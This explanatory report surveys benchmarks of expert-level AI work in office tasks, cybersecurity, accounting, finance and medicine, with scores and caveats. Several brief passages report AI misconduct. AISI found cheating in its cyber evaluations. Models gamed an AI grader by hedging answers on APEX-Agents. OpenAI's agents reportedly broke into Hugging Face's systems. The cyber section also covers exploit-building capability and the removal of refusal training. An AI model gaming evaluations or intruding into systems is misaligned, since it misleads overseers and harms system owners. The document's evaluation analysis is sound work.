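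This makes grading cheaper and more consistent than on the RLI, but it leaves out much of the open-ended work that Epoch found AI does worst. A high score on Agents' Last Exam would therefore be limited evidence that AI can do a profession's less defined work.

Even so, in early results, mainstream agents fully passed an average of less than 1% of tasks on the hardest tier. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, scored under 10% on that tier and below 50% on the easiest one, compared with 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

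A headline score above 50% for a newer model wouldn't contradict the figure of less than 1%. The lower figure covers only the hardest tasks, counts only full passes and averages over many agents, most of which scored close to zero, while a headline score may cover all tiers, give partial credit and describe only the best agent. For example, a hypothetical model that averages 0.7 on 70 easier tasks and 0.2 on the 30 hardest, without completing any of the hardest ones, would have an overall score of (70 × 0.7 + 30 × 0.2) / 100, or 55%, and a full-pass rate of zero on the hardest tier.

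### GDPx and AA-Briefcase

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, objects to choosing tasks by their share of the economy, as GDPval does. In its view, the most advanced models are too expensive for many ordinary tasks and will earn most of their revenue in a few demanding fields. Its benchmark, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), therefore covers 11 fields, including chip design, law, quantitative trading and AI research, but leaves out government, real estate and insurance. SemiAnalysis worked with 14 specialised companies to create 206 tasks.

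When GDPx launched at the start of November 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%.

SemiAnalysis made the tasks very hard so that the test could still distinguish between future models, so these scores don't mean that AI can do about a fifth of the valuable work in these fields. In law and finance, where the normal grading gives no partial credit, practically every model scored zero at launch. In the November update, SemiAnalysis added a second ranking with partial credit for those two fields, because all-or-nothing grading didn't distinguish well enough between models.

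Safety filters also lower some scores, because developers block certain requests in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment research, and a blocked task counts as a failure. SemiAnalysis therefore leaves these fields out of the second ranking, though it argues that either ranking could be the "correct" one. The full test is a better measure of what a customer can get, while the reduced one is a better measure of what the model can do.

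AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, tests whether AI can find the facts it needs when they are scattered across thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files, as in a real office. Its 91 tasks belong to projects that would last several weeks. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%. GDPval, by contrast, gives the AI a short request with the relevant files attached, so the AI has less information to find and sort.

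The table gives the best published result for each test. Newer models may have overtaken those for the RLI, Agents' Last Exam and AA-Briefcase.

| Test | Quality bar | Best score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | At least as good as the freelancer's work, and acceptable to a reasonable client | 15.8% of projects (Claude Fable 5) | July 2026 |
| Epoch Automation Reports | What Epoch expects of an employee | 82% of the rubric on average, with no task passed (Claude Fable 5.2) | November 2026 |
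| Agents' Last Exam | Matches an expert's reference or rubric | Below 50% on the easiest tier and under 10% on the hardest (GPT-5.5) | 2026 |
| GDPx | Meets the task's grading criteria, with no partial credit in law and finance | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | November 2026 |
| AA-Briefcase | Meets every criterion in the rubric | 3% of tasks (Claude Fable 5) | 2026 |

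## What counts as expert level in cybersecurity?

In cybersecurity, a program can usually check whether an attack worked, so graders rarely have to decide what a reasonable client would accept. It is harder to tell how much expertise the attack required, or whether an AI that can carry it out could also do a security professional's job.

### The UK institute's difficulty scale

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, grades cyber tasks by how much experience a person would typically need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes four levels, shown here with the number of tasks at each in the 70-task set AISI uses to compare new and old models.

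| Level | Who could typically solve the task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with 10 years or more | 8 |

Many of the tasks are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver exploits a weakness in a small, self-contained system to retrieve hidden text. They test skills such as cryptography, attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

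AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks in early 2024 and about half by December 2025. Progress was faster on expert tasks, the hardest level. No model could complete one before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

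AISI's levels describe tasks, so a 73% success rate at expert level doesn't mean the model beat 73% of experts or can do 73% of an expert's work. AISI's posts don't include the success rate of people with ten years' experience on the same tasks. A veteran cryptographer might fail most of the website puzzles, so a typical expert could well score below 73% on the full set. Rating tasks by years of experience also groups those that require hard reasoning with those that require obscure knowledge, and a model trained on most of the public literature has a large advantage on the second kind.

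AISI also measures difficulty by how long a task takes human experts. It timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months.

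Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but the test can't show by how much. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI got these results while limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, and says that without the limit success rates are too high for the calculation to work. For the best models, these tasks are therefore saturated. (In July, AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some passes may be worth less than they look.)

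### Simulated corporate networks

A real attack involves dozens of dependent steps across many machines, which short puzzles can't reproduce. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, also criticised the puzzles for representing defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore built "cyber ranges", simulated networks with weaknesses for an attacker to find. The best known, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines that takes 32 steps to capture. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours, but its estimate in an earlier paper was 14, so the human baseline is only approximate.

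In the same paper's tests, GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8, each with 10 million tokens. With ten times as many tokens, Opus 4.6 reached 16 steps. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 and completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10.

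By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. That month, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* that the leading US models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps. The most reliable of them finished all 32 in 6 and 7 out of 10 attempts, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, finished once.

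If each step were independent, finishing 70% of the time would require 98.9% reliability per step, and finishing 10% of the time would require 93.1%. That difference may not matter much to an attacker, since someone with a 10% chance per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But this works only if failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker, and on a defended network a failure may alert the defenders.

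AISI's range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alerts. Its designers deliberately included a route through it, and the attacker starts with access to the network. AISI and CAISI conclude only that a model that finishes the range can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

Other evidence suggests that the missing defences matter. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 22 well-defined challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average scores of 100% for both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, but 52% for evasion, or avoiding detection. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51% for evasion. Evasion is the skill most relevant to a defended network, and it barely improved between two models that otherwise differ a great deal.

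### From finding a flaw to using it

Other tests measure separate stages of an attack. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in software. In August, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But it trailed both models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, or exploit. A high score for finding flaws is therefore weak evidence that a model can exploit them.

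Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. A model is told about a flaw and gets credit for each milestone it reaches, from triggering the fault to running code of its choice. Because of this partial credit, Kimi K3 scored 32% without producing a complete exploit. The most capable models in the July assessment reached the final milestone on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

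ExploitBench is also saturated. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it in September, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to historical flaws might have affected such scores, so it built a second version from flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version and Sol scored 5.5%.

Partial credit can't explain Astra's drop on the newer flaws, since a perfect score on the original benchmark means it reached the final milestone every time. Either it benefited from having seen material about the older flaws, or the newer ones are harder. Either way, a score of 100% on ExploitBench doesn't show that a model can exploit every known browser flaw. But Astra's sevenfold lead over Sol on the newer flaws is good evidence that its improvement didn't come only from memory. During the test, it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

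Irregular tests multi-stage operations with CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan an attack, adapt it and recover from failures. Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from Sol's 27%, and it completed 9 of 10 scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for a model that anyone can download.

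Irregular's FrontierCyber is closest to real offensive work. It sets goals on current, commercially available software and hardware, with no planted flaw and no known solution. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated Easy, 30% of those rated Medium, 39% of those rated Hard and none of those rated Elite. Its higher score on Hard than on Medium suggests that predicted difficulty is only a rough guide to which challenges a model can solve. The same caution applies to AISI's use of years of experience as a measure of difficulty.

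| Test | What it measures | High score | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks | Isolated puzzles | 100% on the six longest (Claude Mythos Preview) | Yes |
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws | 84.5% (GLM-5.3) | Nearly |
| SRE-Bench | Reverse engineering | 88.0% on the first try, 99.2% within four (GPT-6 Astra) | Nearly |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits for known flaws | 100% (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes |
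| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | The same, for recent flaws | 39.0% (GPT-6 Astra) | No |
| ExploitGym | Turning known flaws into exploits | 42.4% (GPT-6 Astra) | No |
| CyScenarioBench | Multi-stage operations | 59% (GPT-6 Astra) | No |
| The Last Ones | Capturing an undefended network | 7 of 10 attempts (a US model) | Nearly |
| FrontierCyber | Attacking real products | 38% (GPT-6 Astra) | No |

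These scores are from May to September 2026, so newer models may have beaten some of them. The developers and testers switched off the safeguards on the leading US models.

### The Firefox test

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, could do serious offensive work on a widely used product. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The model worked offline and without human help, starting from security fixes that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users. Epoch reported a previously unknown flaw to Mozilla, which has fixed it.

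Ament and colleagues say that such attacks used to require a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a leading closed model. But $1,000 is the cost of repeating a method that already works. Epoch spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research, including experiments and preliminary tests, or roughly $17,000 per version. The researchers also built the test environment, so the result shows less about what a complete beginner could do alone.

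Epoch spent a similar amount on Chrome without success. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger model might have worked.

Anthropic had already found that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, could build working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported on 8 June. GLM-5.3's six out of six isn't a better score, because it needed only one successful attack per version, while Anthropic counted each fix separately. But in less than five months, work of this kind went from a closed model with restricted access to one anyone can download.

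### How long does a threshold stay with a few firms?

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) bases its estimate on Epoch's cybersecurity index, which combines several tests. Mantell and Stewart list GLM-5.3 at 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both score 171. The estimate is approximate because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

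AISI found that two earlier open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two estimates are closer than they look because AISI counts from one model's release to the next, while Epoch seems to count back from October. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so its release-to-release lag was about four or five months.

If open-weight models keep trailing the strongest closed models by four to seven months, one that matches GPT-6 Astra, the Critical-rated model OpenAI released in early September, would appear between January and April 2027. Until then, developers' safeguards give defenders what AISI calls "preparation time" to fix weaknesses with the strongest models before attackers have anything comparable. Once the open-weight model is out, users can run it on their own machines, where its developer can't monitor or ban them, and they can often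 remove its training to refuse harmful requests.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April. An average can also hide a bigger gap on the hardest tasks. In July, Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 exploits. But in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 shared Mythos Preview's strength at building complete exploits without help. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits. On balance, once a leading firm crosses a cyber threshold, the capability seems likely to stay confined to a few firms for months, not years.

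The skill needed to use these models is also falling. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organisation RAND, describes a study in which both novices and technically trained people struggled with the harder puzzles, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. People with no security expertise can now solve all of them with an agent. Price is unlikely to stop them either. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its corporate range cost about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the older closed models it resembled. None of these models finished the range.

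### Do the tests cover defensive work?

Many security professionals work on defence. They sort alerts to find the real threats (triage), investigate and contain break-ins (incident response), and fix flaws without disrupting the business (patching). The tests above mostly measure attacking skill. RAND points out that purely offensive tests don't measure how much AI may be helping defenders, so they can't show which side it helps more.

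Some offensive skills carry over to defense. A defender has to find a flaw before fixing it, and analysts use reverse engineering to work out what malicious software does. But defensive work has difficulties that attack tests don't measure. An attacker needs only one success and usually knows when it has happened, while a defender has to pick out real threats from many false alarms. Suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real, and an AI correctly classifies 99% of the real alerts and 99% of the false ones. It would catch practically all the real threats but also flag about 100 false ones. Only about one in eleven of its warnings would be genuine, and an analyst would still have to investigate them all.

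Patching a flaw involves more than writing a correct fix. Security teams often have to test patches to avoid crashing their systems, and many fixes require downtime, according to Axios. A benchmark that checks only whether the flaw is gone would miss much of this work.

Some evaluations have tested defensive skills. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading US models at investigating security incidents and discovering flaws. Like GDPval-AA's ratings, this result compares models only with each other, not with an experienced analyst. In July, AISI's engineers published a case study on using leading models to look for configuration mistakes in their own research platform. This is real defensive work, but it covers only one task at one organisation.

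Evidence from an incident is harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The model was evidently useful enough to try in an emergency, but there was no comparison with how the staff would have managed without it.

A commercial test range that the training company Hack The Box introduced in December 2025 could eventually provide that comparison. Companies can use its thousands of offensive and defensive targets to test AI agents, people and mixed teams. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the range can measure them against a US government framework for the cybersecurity workforce, which would connect the scores to occupations more directly than a set of puzzles does.

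AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which would show much more clearly whether AI can attack a well-defended organisation. Testers would also have to test AI as a defender to find out whether it can do that job. They could give it a working network to protect and score it on the attacks it stops, the false alarms it raises and the legitimate work it interrupts, then compare its scores with those of human security teams under the same conditions.

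## What counts as expert level in finance and accounting?

Finance and accounting have long used exams to decide who is qualified. American accountants must pass a multi-part exam to become certified public accountants (CPAs), and many investment analysts take the three-level Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam. If passing such exams were enough, AI would have reached expert level in accounting years ago. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, averaged 85.1% across the CPA exam and three other accounting exams.

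Yet GPT-4o, a newer model, later scored close to zero on four simplified month-end accounting tasks. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and requires one answer. Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* that closing a company's books means reconciling conflicting files, applying that company's own rules and carrying each result correctly into the next step.

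An exam score is much weaker evidence about the rest of the job for an AI model than for a person. Someone who passes the CPA exam can almost certainly also search a folder, notice that a file is missing and ask a colleague about it, so the exam doesn't need to test those abilities. Both professions also require work experience before they grant the title. An AI model can pass the exam without those abilities or that experience.

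Simple question-and-answer tests have also lost much of their value. Vals AI's *TaxEval*, a set of tax questions, saturated at a top score of 80.38%, and the company no longer runs it on new models. Newer tests put the AI in a simulated workplace instead.

### APEX-Agents

In January 2026, Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce data for AI developers, published *APEX-Agents*, one of the best-known workplace tests for AI. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent 5 to 10 days on invented projects, taking roles such as partner and associate while one of them played the client. Each project produced a "world" of emails, spreadsheets and presentations, with 166 files on average. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks across 33 of these worlds, with 160 each for investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

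In one task, the agent has to calculate Kenvue's price-to-earnings ratio, using the share price from a valuation model in one file and the earnings per share from the accounts in another. Of the 480 tasks, 422 require only a written reply, while others require a document or a slide deck.

Each task has between one and ten yes-or-no criteria, and the agent passes only if it meets them all. Another AI model grades the work, and in a check it agreed with human graders on 98.5% of criteria. The best agent in January, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of tasks. It passed 36.7% at least once in eight attempts, but only 13.4% all eight times.

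In July, Mercor found that some models were raising their scores by hedging. If a task had one correct figure, a model might give two or three, and the grader would find the right one among them. A banker who submitted one valuation using the median and another using the mean would normally be told to pick one. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised test that gives hedged answers no credit. It has 80 tasks per field, and Mercor added missing information to the files so that each task has a single defensible answer.

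Claude Fable 5.1 led the revised test on 8 September with 68.6%. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 84.2%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. These scores aren't directly comparable with January's 24.0%, because clearer tasks are easier to pass, but most of the improvement is probably real. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* reports that the best models had reached 56% to 68% on the original 480 tasks, depending on the field. The page describes its main measure as the average share of criteria met. January's best score on that more generous measure was 39.5%, so the rise is still large.

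Investment banking had become the hardest of the three fields for AI, with a best score of 55.7%, although its tasks were the shortest. Experts estimated that they would take 1.36 hours on average, compared with 2.40 for the legal tasks. A legal memo can contain a mistake and still be mostly right, but many of the banking tasks ask for a single number that depends on a long chain of other numbers. One mistake in that chain, such as a wrong tax rate in a company valuation, makes the final number wrong and fails the task.

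Results on the revised test also depend heavily on whether a model looks for instructions that the request doesn't repeat. For example, an old email may specify which earnings figure to use. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the messages in only about 15% of their runs, though they did much better when they did. Consistency has improved too, with GPT-6 Astra passing 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts.

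Even a perfect score would show competence in only part of these jobs. Before building the test, Mercor surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who said they spent 47% of their time on core work such as modelling and drafting. The rest went on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. Mercor has also published the tasks with their answers, so a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or not.

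### Closing the books

Mercor built a second test, APEX-Accounting, with the financial technology company Ramp. It covers the routine work of closing a company's accounts each month, such as matching records, posting transactions and explaining why spending differed from the budget. The July version had 160 tasks set in 10 fictional companies. The 42 accounting experts who made it had a median of 11 years' experience.

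In one published task, an AI agent has to check whether a law firm correctly recorded the costs it paid on behalf of its clients. If a client will repay a cost, the firm should record it as an asset, not an expense. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 found that two sets of records both showed a balance of zero for these costs, and reported that they agreed. The balance was wrong in both because the firm had recorded $23,500 of outside attorneys' fees as expenses. The model had found the bills but hadn't opened the document showing that the firm could recover the money. It met 11 of the task's 24 criteria.

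Benchek and colleagues examined 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models and found that faulty reasoning was the main problem in 59% to 79% of failures, depending on the model. None came from misusing a tool. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. A better scaffold might not fix such errors, and one modelled on Ramp's own system raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average.

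Claude Fable 5 had the best score in July, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts, and on 58% of the tasks every model failed every attempt. Scores have risen since. In November, Gemini 4 Argon had the best score on a shortened, 100-task version, meeting 71.5% of the criteria. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still concludes that the best agents can't reliably close the books.

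Reliability matters in finance and accounting because the work repeats. A model that gets a reconciliation right 95% of the time has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of getting it right every month for a year. Errors can also carry forward, since each month starts from the previous month's closing balances.

The budget also affected the ranking. With $1 per task, Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria and Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2%. With up to $50, Fable 5 met 55.2%, while Muse Spark improved by less than five points. Larger budgets raised scores, but within any one budget, the tasks on which a model spent the most tended to have the lowest scores. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Harder tasks use more tokens and often still score poorly, so anyone who looked at a single budget might wrongly conclude that extra spending lowers scores.

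### Twelve accountants and Claude Opus 5

None of these scores shows how well a human accountant would do. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, October 2026) reports Mercor's attempt to measure this. Mercor hired 12 licensed CPAs and gave them four simplified tasks from APEX-Accounting to do without AI. Each task required them to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

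| | Accountants | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About 37% on average, ranging from 0% to about 90% | 100% on all 20 attempts |
| Time per task | Mostly 30 to 180 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| Cost per criterion met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

Mercor had planned to measure uplift, meaning how much AI helps an accountant, but the models scored perfectly, so there was no improvement to measure. Among the older models it also tested, OpenAI's o3 exceeded the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%.

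The gap between Claude and the accountants is too large to be luck, even with only 12 people. If they were a random sample of accountants with similar experience, the best of them would on average be at about the 92nd percentile (12/13), and Claude beat that person. It therefore probably passes even the Forecasting Research Institute's 90th-percentile standard on these four tasks. But there is no evidence that the sample was random, and four tasks are a tiny part of an accountant's work. Twenty successes in a row are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%, since a system that failed that often would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding twenty times in a row (0.86²⁰).

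Mercor calls the participants "junior", which may understate their experience. They averaged about five and a half years, more than the four-year minimum for GDPval's experts. The task writers expected juniors to average 30% and mid-level accountants 55%. The juniors did slightly better than expected, so the prediction for mid-level accountants may also be a little low, but it would have to be very wrong for them to match Claude.

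A better objection is that the tasks suited AI. The people who wrote them originally wanted AI models to fail, so they added realistic details that were easy to miss and that affected later calculations. One overlooked number could ruin a person's score, and current models are good at working through hundreds of small details. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and had never seen the company before, whereas a real accountant usually knows the client's habits after a few months. Barton acknowledges all this and says the results don't mean that accountants are replaceable.

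A smaller problem with the cost comparison is that it counts only criteria met, so the accountants' figure is higher both because they were slower and because they were less accurate. If 37% is the share of criteria they met, an accountant's attempt cost about 18 times as much as Claude's, and the rest of the 49-fold difference comes from accuracy. The comparison also leaves out the time someone would spend checking Claude's tables, though a system that is always right needs less checking.

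The study is strong evidence that AI outperforms fairly experienced accountants when the task is well defined and the answer is somewhere in the files. The CPAs averaged 37% on simplified tasks, so on the full APEX-Accounting tasks they might score far below the top AI score of 71.5%. A low AI score can't show that AI is below expert level if a single expert would also struggle with the tasks. Barton says some benchmark tasks have become so elaborate that many experts spend tens of hours building them, and one person couldn't complete them without similar time and help.

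### What the client didn't ask

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests whether an agent notices a problem that nobody mentioned, which Mercor's four tasks mostly didn't test. The tax version, DAYJOB: Tax, has 50 assignments and 1,789 files, including tax returns, contracts and a photograph of a handwritten receipt. In one assignment, the client contact at a company that services industrial silos assumes it operates only in Alabama. A log of its crews shows them working in five states, which could create tax obligations in all of them.

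In another case, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. Homeowners in the United States can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent compared the two dates and correctly concluded that both would qualify.

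GPT-6 Astra didn't tell her she had a deadline to sell in any of its five attempts, while Claude Opus mentioned it in all five. For a sale at the end of August 2027, the five years would begin in August 2022, exactly two years before she moved out. If she sold any later, she would no longer meet the rule and could owe tax on the whole profit.

A good tax adviser would surely mention the risk of a delayed sale, even though Anna asked about two dates and the later one was seven months before the deadline. An adviser who listed every remote risk would bury the important ones, but property sales do get delayed, the possible loss is large, and the warning takes one sentence. Grading only the answer to the client's question can overstate an AI's ability, since both models could have scored full marks on a test that asked which date was better.

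Noticing one deadline doesn't make Claude a reliable adviser. In another case, Claude Opus 5.5 told a separating couple that they weren't legally married without verifying it, and based its advice about their retirement accounts on that assumption.

An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of an assignment's criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of the time, Fable 5.1 9.6% and Opus 5.5 9.2%. If each model made five attempts at each assignment, as in Anna's case, they passed 27, 24 and 23 times out of 250, and those differences are too small to rank the models reliably. Scores from human tax advisers on the same files would make the 10.8% much easier to interpret. Given how the CPAs did on Mercor's tasks, it isn't safe to assume that a typical adviser would pass.

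Mercor and Surge AI both sell data to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in these results. Exposing a weakness helps them promote data that might fix it. Mercor offers more than 50,000 ready-made training tasks, and Surge AI regularly publishes posts about how much models improved after training on its datasets. This concern applies less to the accounting comparison, since a perfect score leaves no weakness to fix, though rapid progress is also good publicity for a data supplier. The more concrete problem is that Mercor kept the simulated companies on which three leading models had scored poorly for APEX-Accounting, so the low scores partly reflect how it chose the tasks.

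### Vals AI's finance tests

Vals AI, which tests models on professional work, runs a test of a financial analyst's core tasks called *Finance Agent v2*. In June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.86%, counting partial credit. When an answer had to be perfect, every model scored below 46%. By the end of August, the top score with partial credit had risen only to 60.60%, according to *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a guide from AllMind, which sells financial research tools.

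Changing a benchmark's version can hide or exaggerate progress. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.37% on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* in May. A month later, its successor, Opus 4.8, scored 53.92% on the new version, presumably because the questions were harder. The Decoder reported that o3 had led an earlier Vals AI test with 48.3%.

Models did best on questions that only required finding information, which Vals AI describes as easy but time-consuming for analysts. They were less reliable on multi-step work that needed precise numbers and knowledge of industry conventions. AI could therefore save analysts many hours before it does any work that requires their expertise.

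People still seem to do better than AI on longer work. Almost every model scored zero on GDPx's finance tasks at launch. AllMind also cites Deep FinResearch Bench, which grades complete investment research reports on a four-point scale. Professional analysts averaged 2.84 and AI averaged 2.31, so neither group came close to full marks.

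## What counts as expert level in healthcare?

Tests of medical AI range from exam questions to the care of real patients. The tests closest to real care are the most informative, but also the slowest and most expensive. Most claims that AI outperforms doctors therefore come from written cases and simulations.

### Exams and published cases

Exam questions no longer separate the best models. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project for evaluating medical AI, ran eight models on eight tests and dropped three tests of medical knowledge because the top three models each scored at least 85 out of 100. One of the dropped tests uses official board exam scores to compare models with resident physicians, who are doctors training in a specialty. As with accounting exams, passing is weaker evidence of expertise for an AI than for a resident, who also has years of supervised practice with patients.

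Difficult published cases test more of a doctor's reasoning. The New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) regularly publishes puzzling hospital cases with their final diagnoses. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024, on 143 of these cases. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases but ranked it first in only 52%. Such a list is useful to a doctor who will order tests to narrow it down, but an AI working alone would have to choose one diagnosis from it.

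*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes a harder version of this test, which Microsoft built from 304 NEJM cases. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary and must ask another AI model for every further finding. Each visit and test adds to the cost. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses and choose tests. It diagnosed up to 85.5% of the cases correctly, while 21 experienced generalists averaged 20%.

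*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objects that the study denied those doctors textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues, which they would normally use. Some restriction was hard to avoid, since the journal has published the answers and doctors could have looked them up online. But published cases may also have been in the models' training data, although Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference between o1-preview's results on cases from before and after its training data ended. Generalists are also a weak reference for "expert" here. They would normally refer a baffling neurological case to a neurologist, so the 20% measures how generalists do when they can't refer anyone.

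A peer-reviewed version of the study appeared in October 2026. *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (Fox News, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO was 83% accurate, and *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes it as more than twice as accurate as generalists. Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), had put the ratio at more than four, so the doctors probably did better this time. The new version used two sets of cases, but it was still a simulation, as *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) points out.

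AI can also beat doctors who have their usual references. On five written cases about managing a patient's care, o1-preview scored a median of 86%. Doctors who could search the internet and use clinical reference works scored 34%, and doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 41%. But five cases is a very small sample, and on six diagnostic cases the difference between o1-preview (97%) and doctors with references (74%) wasn't statistically significant.

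### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, uses rubrics to grade answers to health questions. According to TechRound's *What is OpenAI HealthBench*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries and collected 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending with a question that the model must answer. Doctors wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation. They gave each criterion a weight of up to 10 points, or a penalty if meeting it would mislead the user. There are 48,562 criteria in all, or nearly 10 per conversation. GPT-4.1 checks which ones the answer meets, and the score is:

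score = (points earned − penalties) / total positive points

OpenAI averages this over all the conversations. Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain, and the rubric (made up for illustration) has these criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance now | +10 |
| Asks when the pain began | +5 |
| Explains the possible causes clearly | +5 |
| Suggests waiting until morning | −8 |

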